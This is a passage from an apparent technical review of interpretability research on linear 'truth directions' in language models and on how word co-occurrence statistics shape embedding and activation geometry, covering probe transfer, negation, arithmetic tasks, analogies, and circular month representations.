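The relative sizes of t_P and t_G account for this. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G about 0.10. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues chose, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, t_G explained more and t_P was shrinking. These shares are roughly proportional to the vectors' squared lengths, so the calculation with four sentences predicts inversion at layer 7, little or no separation of negated statements around layer 12, and successful transfer in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude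 that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

The evidence for this transition is good in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but not every model completes it as fully. Levinstein and Herrmann found their failures in the last nine layers of LLaMA-30B, well after t_P should have faded. They used an older model and a non-linear classifier, and they took activations from the last word of each sentence rather than the full stop. Any of these differences could explain the failures.

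Whether a truth direction carries over to negated statements also depends on the model, according to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations of the same statements in eight Llama models. Transfer succeeded on none of the six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Four kinds of probe gave similar results in the more capable models, so Bao and colleagues attribute the failure to the weaker models rather than to the probes.

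However, they set a low bar by counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and they tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where t_P and t_G are about equally strong, so the results should be mixed. A weaker model might separate the two directions only in later layers, which this experiment would not detect.

As a control, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes trained on the randomized model's activations for statements about animals had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The truth direction in the trained model was therefore not an artifact of fitting probes to arbitrary activations.

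Probes trained on single statements also transferred to sentences with "and" and "or", though less well to "or" on three of the topics. Using such a probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions modestly improved accuracy. The probe accepted 80% of the sampled answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% of all sampled answers.

### Counting and arithmetic

A model can judge "Paris is in France" by recalling one fact. Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks to find out what happens when it must also work something out. In the shortened examples below, F stands for factual and A for arithmetic. The last column gives the share of the total variance in the activations that lies along the task's own truth direction, at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

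| Task | What it requires | Example | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | 3.3% |
| F4 | A count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | 1.1% |
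| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston | 1.1% |
| A1 | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

For F0 to F3, probes trained and tested on the same task became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. For the other tasks, truth directions emerged only in later layers, and most were weaker. The model can solve F3 by checking whether both cities are in the country, as in F2, even though F3 looks like a counting task. Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list and found that most of the drop in performance occurred when they added the third city. The need to count therefore seems to matter more than list length.

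Probes transferred poorly to the harder tasks, even from closely related ones. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on F4 itself. A probe trained on two-operation arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-operation arithmetic. By contrast, a probe trained on single-operation arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks at layer 25. The arithmetic and factual tasks share neither words nor subject matter, so this is strong evidence for a direction that is not specific to geography.

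The weak results could mean that the models do not compute the count or the sum, or that they do but do not represent the statement's truth linearly. Poulis and colleagues did not measure whether the models could answer the questions, so we cannot tell which explanation is right. The wrong arithmetic answers were also within 10 of the right ones, which ruled out rough estimation as a shortcut but made the task harder. They acknowledge that the statements also got longer as difficulty increased.

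### Asking the model to judge the statement

Most experiments give the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements with the question "Is the following correct?" before them and "Answer:" after them. With the question added, the truth directions for the simplest factual tasks (F0 to F2) were almost perpendicular to those for bare statements. Probes trained on bare statements also lost much of their accuracy at certain layers when tested on activations from the version with the question. Different wordings of the question produced very similar directions.

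Adding the question improved some kinds of transfer. At layer 25, the average AUROC of the single-operation probe on the three simplest factual tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.0. The two-operation probe had transferred only weakly between bare statements, but it reached 0.96 when the question was added. Transfer to the harder counting tasks remained poor. In the two Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly when probes trained on counting were tested on simple facts.

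Poulis and colleagues used control prompts to help identify the cause. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference. But when they kept the question and dropped the word "Answer", the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. When they kept "Answer:" and replaced the question with nonsense ("Green table running bright"), the direction changed, though less than with the full prompt, and transfer did not improve.

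So the question alone is not enough to change the direction, and the word "Answer" alone is not enough to improve transfer. One plausible explanation is that with both in place, the last activation holds the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to output, whereas after a bare statement it holds information about a sentence that has just ended. (Premises and earlier conversation can also shift a truth direction, but those experiments add information rather than an instruction.)

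### General and domain-specific directions

Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty of a task, while Ying and colleagues varied the kind of truth in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They used Gemini 3 Pro to generate statements that are true or false by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), by observation, by logic or within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), and adapted descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour from an existing dataset. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of these five types transferred well to the others, but not to the two kinds of lying that separated poorly from ordinary truth in the earlier comparison of domains.

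One of those exceptions is the set with inverted expectations, where the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie. A probe that learned factual truth from this set would learn it with the labels reversed, and its AUROC on ordinary facts would be close to 0. The actual AUROC of about 0.28 could therefore partly reflect a shared truth direction with reversed labels, rather than the lack of a shared direction.

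They propose that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work in all domains to ones that work in only one. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The process found five perpendicular directions that each classified every domain well. After removing the general directions and others shared by subsets of the domains, they still found directions that worked in a single domain and performed near chance elsewhere. In a separate experiment, they erased the linearly readable truth information for one of the five types. Probes for the remaining types still worked on their own type, but each transferred to only some of the other domains.

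This shows that many directions can be used to read truth, but not that the model stores many truth features. In the two-dimensional example from the beginning, truth always adds (2, 0) to an activation, and the probe (1, −1) separates the statements perfectly. Removing the probe's direction leaves only the position along (1, 1), but truth still raises that position, and the AUROC along it is 0.75. A single stored feature can therefore produce a series of usable probes at right angles to one another. The directions that work in only one domain are better evidence for separate features, though those features may merely correlate with truth in that domain.

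Ying and colleagues also asked why some probes transfer and others do not. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes' weights explained 56% of the variation in transfer performance. A version that takes into account how the activations vary explained 98%:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

The matrix Σ is the covariance of the test activations. Suppose that the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and that each activation has two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, so the probes look nearly opposite. The adjusted cosine is (1 − 0.09) / (1 + 0.09), or about 0.83, because the probes differ only in their weight on the second number, which hardly varies.

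This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe sorts that data almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate with it will also do well, so the 98% is less surprising than it first appears. Still, nearly perpendicular probes, like those with and without an instruction, can in principle give similar scores, and only a transfer test shows whether they do.

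Steering gave a less favourable result for the general direction. On 1,024 factual questions, Ying and colleagues shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since an increase of 0.05 improves the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction also included sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy reduced the difference even more. The experiment therefore does not rule out that a general direction for factual truth affects what the model outputs.

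### Does the number of dimensions depend on knowledge?

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) suggests that models represent truth in fewer dimensions when they have learned the facts. Vicidomini, an independent researcher working alone, tested 14 small models with roughly 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and most comparisons use 250 pairs of statements.

The method starts from pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracts one activation from the other, and finds the direction along which these differences are largest overall. Swapping "true" and "false" within a pair only reverses the sign of its difference, so the method needs labels only to decide which end of the direction is true. Vicidomini compared this single axis with an ordinary linear probe. The AUROCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B were as follows:

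| Statements | Single axis | Linear probe | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, which includes many obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed 32% of 200 CounterFact prompts. Vicidomini attributes the slightly larger gap on CounterFact to facts that the model does not know, and the much larger gap on the mixture to the variety of the material. The reported figures do not support the claim that the gap shrinks within each model family as the share of known facts rises. In the two Granite models, the two Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models, the model that knows more of the facts has the larger gap.

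A gap between the probe and the axis also does not show that truth occupies more than one dimension, because a linear probe reads activations along a single direction too. Another feature that overlaps with truth is enough to create the gap, as in the earlier example with European countries. The gap also depends on the choice of token. When Vicidomini removed the full stop, making the answer word the last token, the average gap in six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016.

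The results on negation are more convincing, because a small base model shows the same pattern as larger models. At layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on negated statements. The cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements was −0.415, close to the −0.38 in the example with Paris. Evidently, t_P is still the longer vector halfway through this model's layers.

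### What "a truth direction" can mean

A truth direction is specific to a model, layer, set of statements, token and type of prompt, though some of these conditions matter less than others. In the middle and later layers of a reasonably capable model, one direction can separate true and false short factual statements across topics, both affirmative and negated, so "truth direction" is a fair name for it. However, it is not a general detector of falsehood, since it may fail when the model has to count or is deferring to a user. It is also not unique, because many probes can recover the same information.

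In the early layers, the name is misleading. The direction that separates affirmative statements there mostly reflects whether the subject and the attribute belong together. To get from this to truth, the model has to take "not" into account. If m is +1 when the words belong together and −1 when they do not, then

τ = m · p

No weighted sum of m and p can reproduce this product for all four sentences about Paris, so a linear truth direction in the later layers depends on an earlier non-linear step. Co-occurrence statistics could plausibly explain m, but an explanation of t_G also has to account for the multiplication.

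## How word co-occurrence shapes the geometry of word vectors

Researchers understand the link between co-occurrence and geometry best in word-embedding models, which are far simpler than transformers. These models, of which word2vec (2013) is the best known, give each word a single vector that stays the same in every sentence. They learn the vectors only from how often words appear near each other, so researchers can calculate the vectors' geometry from the co-occurrence counts.

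### From counts to vectors

word2vec learns to tell real word pairs from fake ones. A real pair consists of two words that appear close together in the text. For each real pair, the program makes k fake ones by replacing the second word with a random word from the text. Each word i has a vector w_i for when it comes first in a pair and another vector c_i for when it comes second. The model estimates the probability that the pair (i, j) is real as σ(w_i · c_j), where σ is the same function that a linear probe uses.

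The pair turns up among the real pairs in proportion to P_ij, and among the fake ones in proportion to k P_i P_j. The most accurate estimate is therefore

σ(w_i · c_j) = P_ij / (P_ij + k P_i P_j)

Solving for the dot product gives

w_i · c_j = log [P_ij / (P_i P_j)] − log k = PMI(i, j) − log k

The main result of *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) is that word2vec approximates a table of PMI values, each reduced by log k, without computing the table. Here k is the number of negative samples per real pair, and logarithms are natural throughout this section. In the Wikipedia counts used earlier, "cherry" and "pie" appear together 20.8 times as often as chance predicts. With k = 5, their dot product should be log(20.8 / 5), or 1.43, which corresponds to a probability of 0.81 that the pair is real.

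The match is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions. A vocabulary of 25,000 words has more than 300 million pairs, and vectors with a few hundred numbers cannot fit them all exactly. Levy and Goldberg also calculated the closest low-dimensional fit to a PMI table directly. These vectors were at least as good as word2vec's on tests of word similarity but worse on analogies. They suspected that word2vec did better on analogies because it gives some pairs more weight than others. Predicting the geometry therefore requires knowing how word2vec distributes error among the pairs, as well as what it approximates.

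Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use an answer that two of them had published with other colleagues in 2025. It replaces PMI with a normalised co-occurrence matrix, M*, whose entries are

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the average of the actual and the chance probability. When the two probabilities are similar, M* almost equals PMI. It always lies between −2 and 2, however, so extreme pairs have less influence on the fit:

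| Pair | Ratio to chance | PMI (natural log) | M* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| information, data | 1.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| cherry, pie | 20.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| cherry, computer | 0.01 | −4.6 | −2.0 |

Training word2vec is approximately the same as choosing one vector per word so that the dot products w_i · w_j are as close as possible to M*_ij, measured by the sum of squared errors. This problem has a known solution, which uses the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector φ is a list with one number per word, which M* multiplies into a multiple of itself, and that multiple is its eigenvalue λ. Any symmetric matrix is a sum over its eigenvectors:

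M*_ij = λ₁ φ₁(i) φ₁(j) + λ₂ φ₂(i) φ₂(j) + …

If the eigenvalues are positive, a word vector whose coordinates are

w_i = (√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …)

has exactly the right dot products with all the others. A model with only d dimensions does best by keeping the d largest eigenvalues. Each coordinate is thus an eigenvector entry times the square root of its eigenvalue, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues determine the overall shape. Rotating all the vectors together leaves the dot products unchanged, so the result fixes distances and angles but not the meaning of any single number.

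About half the eigenvalues of the Wikipedia matrix are negative. One can drop them or, for the version of word2vec with two vectors per word, use their absolute values. Karkada and colleagues say this is why their theory usually predicts the relative sizes of the coordinates correctly but not their absolute scale.

The studies below compute word vectors by applying this kind of formula to Wikipedia counts instead of running word2vec. A match between their predictions and these vectors supports their assumptions about the counts, but it doesn't test whether word2vec's training produces the same vectors.

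### Binary attributes and analogies

Word vectors are famous for their analogies. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". An invented example with just these four words, all equally frequent, shows how this can come from counts. Let s be +1 for masculine words and −1 for feminine ones, and let t be +1 for royal words and −1 for the others. Suppose that for any two words

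P_ij / (P_i P_j) = 1 + 0.16 s s′ + 0.36 t t′

where s and t belong to the first word and s′ and t′ to the second. Words that share an attribute appear together more often, and royalty matters more than gender. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table shows this ratio minus 1 instead of M*:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| king | 0.52 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.52 |
| queen | 0.20 | 0.52 | −0.52 | −0.20 |
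| man | −0.20 | −0.52 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| woman | −0.52 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

Multiplying this table by the list of t values (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 1.44 times the same list, so royalty is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.44. Scaled to length 1, its entries are ±½, and the royalty coordinate is ½ × √1.44 = 0.6 for royal words and −0.6 for the others. The list of s values is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.64, which gives a gender coordinate of ±0.4. The word vectors, with gender first, are

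king = (0.4, 0.6), queen = (−0.4, 0.6), man = (0.4, −0.6), woman = (−0.4, −0.6)

The vectors' dot products reproduce every entry in the table. King − man + woman is (0.4, 0.6) − (0.4, −0.6) + (−0.4, −0.6) = (−0.4, 0.6), which is the vector for "queen". The difference between a masculine word and its feminine counterpart is (0.8, 0) for both pairs, so gender is a direction. If the vectors had only one dimension, they would encode royalty but not gender, and "king" and "queen" would be identical.

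In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) generalise this idea to any number of binary attributes. Their main assumption is that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. Independent effects multiply, so with the same two strengths the ratio becomes

(1 + 0.16 s s′)(1 + 0.36 t t′) = 1 + 0.16 s s′ + 0.36 t t′ + 0.0576 s s′ t t′

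The last term creates a third eigenvector, proportional to the product of gender and royalty. This gives each vector a third coordinate, which is 0.24 for "king" and "woman" and −0.24 for "queen" and "man". King − man + woman is now (−0.4, 0.6, 0.72), while queen is (−0.4, 0.6, −0.24). The nearest word is "king", so the analogy fails.

Taking logarithms solves the problem because it turns the product back into a sum:

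PMI = log(1 + 0.16 s s′) + log(1 + 0.36 t t′)

Since s s′ can only be +1 or −1, the first term equals a constant plus a multiple of s s′, and similarly for the second, so no product of different attributes remains. Korchinski and colleagues prove that, with d attributes, the PMI matrix has rank at most d + 1 and analogies hold exactly, however strong each attribute is. Without the logarithm, analogies are nearly perfect only if the attributes are weak and similar in strength and the vectors have few dimensions.

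They compared these predictions with word vectors built from Wikipedia text, using a standard set of 19,544 analogies that includes plurals, superlatives and nationalities. As the theory predicts, vectors built from log ratios did better than vectors built from raw ratios. The accuracy of the log-ratio vectors also levelled off as they added dimensions, whereas the theory predicts that raw-ratio vectors eventually get worse.

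The assumption of independence had a precursor. Earlier theories postulated that, for any nearby word χ,

p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) ≈ p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman)

If this holds exactly and the vectors have enough dimensions, the analogy follows. It holds in the attribute model because changing only a word's gender always changes how often it appears near a given neighbour by the same factor. The model also explains which directions come first and how many dimensions an analogy needs. Unlike one earlier theory, it does not assume that words are spread evenly in all directions. That assumption would make the leading eigenvalues equal, but they differ widely in the Wikipedia data.

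Real words are less regular than the theory assumes. Some, like "bank", have several meanings, many attributes are not binary, and most combinations of attributes have no word. The missing combinations matter little. When Korchinski and colleagues simulated 12 attributes, deleted 85% of the 4,096 possible words and added noise to the counts, the analogies still worked well with at least 12 dimensions. They did not test the theory on a language model, but they cite work by others that finds similar directions in such models.

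### Months on a circle and years on a curve

Gender and royalty each split words into two groups, but the months come in an order that repeats every year. Karkada and colleagues assume that how often two months appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. January and March should then have the same ratio as June and August. They call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount does not change the ratio.

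To see why it leads to a circle, suppose that M* for two months were exactly

M*_ij = A cos(θ_i − θ_j)

where θ is a month's position in the year as an angle, with 30 degrees per month. The cosine of a difference expands to

A cos(θ_i − θ_j) = A cos θ_i cos θ_j + A sin θ_i sin θ_j

The right-hand side is the dot product of two vectors of the form √A (cos θ, sin θ). These are the word vectors, and they lie on a circle in calendar order.

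Actual co-occurrence does not follow a single cosine, but any function that depends only on the time between months is a sum of cosines that repeat once a year, twice a year and so on. Each contributes its own pair of coordinates. Karkada and colleagues prove this for any set of words spaced evenly around a cycle. In the Wikipedia counts, M* falls roughly exponentially with the time between months, like exp(−Δx/σ). Here Δx is measured in half-years, so the whole year has length 2. For this case, the amplitude of the nth pair is proportional to

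1 / √(1 + π² σ² n²)

If σ is 1, so that co-occurrence takes half a year to fall by a factor of e, the second pair has about half the amplitude of the first, and the third pair has about one third. With many words around the cycle, the first pair accounts for about 59% of the variance, so a plot of the first two principal components shows a circle. The second pair rises and falls twice a year, which bends the circle into a saddle in three dimensions.

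Historical years don't repeat, so the sequence has two ends. Karkada and colleagues solve this case and again obtain waves, but the waves' frequencies are no longer whole multiples of one another. The slowest wave contrasts early years with late ones, and the next contrasts the middle of the period with both ends. These two waves together trace an open curve, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

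These predictions fit the word vectors well. Karkada and colleagues counted words within 16 positions of each other in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. In the resulting vectors, the months form a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 form a rippled curve. Exceptions occur where the symmetry breaks down. "May" is out of place because it is also an auxiliary verb, and the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which many articles discuss. When the researchers treated phrases like "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates also followed the predicted waves.

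The months again form a circle and the years a curve in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. These activations were recorded at the last token of prompts such as "The month of the year is January". In this kind of prompt, "May" moves towards its proper place across the layers, but it stays out of place when the model is given the word alone. Fixed word vectors cannot use context in this way. The model also processes numbers one digit at a time, which makes the activations for years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, more similar than the theory predicts.

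A similar pattern appears for the 48 contiguous US states. If co-occurrence depends on the distance between states, the theory predicts that the leading components vary slowly across the map. The prediction holds for both the word vectors and Gemma's activations, after excluding an activation component that mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others.

Most of these comparisons rely on plots, not on a numerical measure of fit. They show that the language model has the geometry expected from the counts, but not that the counts caused it. Testing for a causal link would require training a language model on altered text. Other researchers have found that transformers learn simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones, which is some indirect support for such a link.

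#### Reading a year from a curve

It may seem surprising that a linear probe can read the year from these vectors, since the years lie on a curve. The probe can do so because it combines many waves. For evenly spaced positions x between −1 and 1 on a cycle, the position itself is a sum of sines:

x = (2/π) [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …]

A linear probe can add up the sines in the word vectors with these weights. With the first pair of coordinates, the squared error is 39% of the variance in x. With five pairs it falls to 11%, and with ten to 6%. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for a one-dimensional concept, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/r, where r is the number of principal components. For a two-dimensional concept such as location, they prove a weaker bound of 1/√r.

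Their proof covers concepts that repeat, but they tested it on the years from 1900 to 2020, which don't repeat. They trained linear probes on 60 randomly chosen years and tested them on 60 others, repeating this 100 times. The error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. When the probes used 60 components, one for each training year, they fitted the training years perfectly but made large errors on the test years. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, prevented the large test errors.

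A successful linear probe therefore doesn't show that a model stores a quantity along a line. The overlap between features, described earlier, is another reason that what a probe reads can differ from how the model stores it. For binary labels such as true and false, the probe's success also doesn't show how the model arranges the statements on either side of the boundary.

### Why the circle survives without the month pairs

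Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on how often months appear near each other. They set P_ij to P_i P_j for every pair of months, which makes M* zero for those pairs, and left the other counts unchanged. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months appear together, but deleting sentences would also have changed how often the months appear near other words. In vectors with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products were close to the original month–month values of M*.

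The circle survives because the months aren't the only words that depend on the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" shows the opposite pattern. Both words and months reflect a latent variable, the time of year a passage is about, which the text need not state. Suppose that the probability of word i at time of year t is

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − t_i)]

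where t_i is the word's peak season and g is highest at the peak and averages zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the time of year, averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i P_j [1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

where K depends only on how far apart their seasons are. The latent variable therefore produces translation symmetry, which the previous argument had to assume.

Suppose g is 0.8 times a cosine, so that each word is 1.8 times as common as usual at its peak. Then K is 0.32 times a cosine. Two words with the same peak appear together 1.32 times as often as they would by chance, and two words that peak half a year apart appear together 0.68 times as often. For simplicity, let the matrix be K itself. For N words spread evenly over the year, its two leading eigenvalues are each 0.16 N, which is 1.92 for the 12 months alone and 160 for 1,000 seasonal words. Erasing the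 month–month block from the larger matrix changes it by at most 1.92 in any direction, or 1.2% of its leading eigenvalues.

One can also see this from the vector of a single month. By the definition of an eigenvector, the entry for "December" is a weighted sum of the entries for all the other words:

φ(December) = (1/λ) × [sum over all words j of M*(December, j) φ(j)]

The other months supply only a few of the terms that determine December's position. Hundreds of seasonal words, such as "ski" and "snow", put December in the same place without them. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of dimensions, the effect of erasing a fixed set of word pairs vanishes as the number of seasonal words grows.

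The circle also depends on the vectors having a limited number of dimensions. If they had enough dimensions to reproduce M* exactly, the dot products between different months would be zero, and the circle would disappear. With fewer dimensions, the vectors keep only the strongest patterns, which fill in the missing counts.

Further tests support this account. With the month pairs still erased, adding just 10 strongly seasonal words to the 12 months was enough to recover the circle. Adding the 17 number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not recover it, because those words have no season. The 100 most seasonal words gave a very accurate circle, and adding seasonal words reduced the error faster than adding random ones.

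The same argument applies to analogies, which persisted when Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) deleted the sentences containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen". Korchinski and colleagues' model with eight attributes has 256 words, so its matrix has 65,536 entries. Only 256 entries, or 0.4%, link words that differ in gender and nothing else. Erasing them has little effect on the gender direction because the many other entries still reflect gender. When Korchinski and colleagues removed such pairs from the Wikipedia data, accuracy also fell only slightly.

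When a word has both binary attributes and a season, and these act independently, their contributions to PMI add up. Karkada and colleagues show that the circle is then at right angles to the attribute directions, so neither affects the other.

### Categories and subcategories

Many concepts are neither binary nor continuous but form a hierarchy. For example, owls are a kind of bird, and birds are a kind of animal. WordNet, a database of English word meanings, records these relationships as a graph. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, assume that, on average, M* depends only on the number of steps between two words in this graph and falls as the number grows. In Wikipedia, the average is close to an exponential curve:

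M* ≈ 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × steps)

This gives about 0.57 for words one step apart, such as "bird" and "animal", 0.17 for words two steps apart, and 0.05 for three. The theory does not account for how individual pairs vary around these averages.

Nava and Wyart's simplest example has seven words. "Organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Swapping the two branches below any word leaves all the distances unchanged. Nava and Wyart prove that, because of this symmetry, some eigenvectors give all words at the same level the same value. Each of the others contrasts the two branches below one word and is zero everywhere else.

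The leading contrasts go from coarse to fine. For the seven words, the fitted curve gives the following four largest eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalue | What the eigenvector separates |
| --- | --- |
| 3.47 | Nothing: all seven words have the same sign |
| 2.71 | Plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish |
| 1.80 | Flower from tree |
| 1.80 | Bird from fish |

The contrast between flower and tree involves only two words. Its eigenvalue is M* for a word with itself minus M* for the pair, or 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80. The contrast between plants and animals involves six words, and co-occurrences within each group of three increase its eigenvalue. Keeping more dimensions therefore adds finer categories. The last two eigenvalues are equal, so any mixture of those two contrasts is also an eigenvector, and real data will usually show mixtures.

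To test this more widely, Nava and Wyart took trees of 15 words from many parts of WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting word. Any combination of eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue is also an eigenvector, so instead of comparing individual eigenvectors, they measured the overlap between the spaces spanned by the first k predicted and first k actual ones. The overlap was well above that found after shuffling the words. The result was the same with a different decay curve and with smaller trees of seven words, for most of the 144 starting words that had enough subcategories.

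For language models, Nava and Wyart mainly examined the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B. The unembeddings also matched the predictions much better than shuffled vectors did. The match was much weaker for activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B. This is a significant limitation because researchers find truth directions in activations. However, the prompts were single words or names, such as "Animal", and they did not search for a better layer. Activations might fit better with context, as they did for "May".

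Nava and Wyart also challenge the idea that this geometry arises because it is useful to the model. Park and colleagues argued that a model should be able to change "bird" to "fish" without changing whether the word refers to an animal, so the vector from "animal" to "bird" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". They found that this was roughly true of Gemma's unembeddings. But when Nava and Wyart built vectors from the fitted curve alone, these were also nearly perpendicular, even though they served no function. A neat geometric arrangement is therefore weak evidence that a model learned it for a purpose, and the same caution applies to directions for truth.

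None of these papers derives a truth direction. Each starts from a property that a word has regardless of the sentence, such as referring to royalty, a time in winter or a kind of bird, and no word is true or false on its own. But the latent-variable argument also works for a hidden property of a whole passage, as long as that property affects many of the words in it.

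## Linear structure from next-token prediction

word2vec learns from pairs of nearby words, but a language model predicts each token from everything before it. With f(x) for the final activation after a context x and g(y) for the unembedding of a token y, softmax gives y the probability

p̂(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. If gender is a direction among the unembeddings, g(queen) − g(king) should be parallel to g(woman) − g(man). Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, ask why training on text would make these differences parallel.

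### Contexts and tokens with shared concepts

Jiang and colleagues assume that binary latent variables, which they call concepts, underlie both contexts and tokens. Each token corresponds to a unique setting of all the concepts. For example, "queen" is royal and feminine. A context fixes only some of the concepts. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. The probability of the next token depends only on the concepts that the context fixes. Concepts may depend on one another, as they would if royal people in text were more often men.

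### Matching log-odds

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities after the same context has a simple form, because the sum in the denominator cancels:

log [p̂(queen | x) / p̂(king | x)] = f(x) · [g(queen) − g(king)]

Suppose that, after every context that leaves gender open, feminine words are 40% likely and masculine ones 60%, whatever else the words mean. The log-odds are then log(0.4 / 0.6), or −0.41, for both "queen" against "king" and "woman" against "man". As an invented example, let f(x) be (1, 1, 0) for a context about royalty and (1, −1, 0) for one about commoners. If g(queen) − g(king) is (a, b, c), then

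a + b = −0.41 and a − b = −0.41

so a is −0.41 and b is 0. The same equations hold for g(woman) − g(man), so the two differences agree in their first two numbers. The third number can be anything, because neither context vector extends in that direction.

Jiang and colleagues prove this for any number of concepts. Their theorem assumes that, after every context that leaves a concept open, the model gives the same log-odds to every pair of tokens that differ only in that concept. These log-odds must also match how common the concept's two values are overall. The differences between the paired tokens' vectors are then parallel when projected onto the span of those contexts' vectors.

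If the concepts are independent, the text itself has matching log-odds. But the theorem also applies the assumption to tokens that the context rules out. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", both "man" and "woman" have probability zero in this model of text, so the data do not determine their ratio.

The projection also removes much of the relevant information. If feminine and masculine words are equally common, the log-odds are zero and the projected differences are zero vectors, which have no direction. Gender affects the prediction most after contexts that determine the gender, but the theorem does not cover those contexts.

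For a concept that depends directly on k others, the projected differences lie in a subspace of at most 2ᵏ dimensions instead of on a line. Jiang and colleagues give truthfulness as an example of a concept with such a subspace, citing Li and colleagues' attention-head experiments. If truth depended only on polarity, the limit would be two dimensions, which would fit the two truth-related directions that Bürger and colleagues found. This analogy is loose, because 2ᵏ is only an upper limit and the theorem is about unembeddings.

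### Why gradient descent aligns the differences

Models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Often, many settings of the weights reduce the loss equally well. Gradient descent tends to reach some of these solutions and not others, and this tendency is called its implicit bias.

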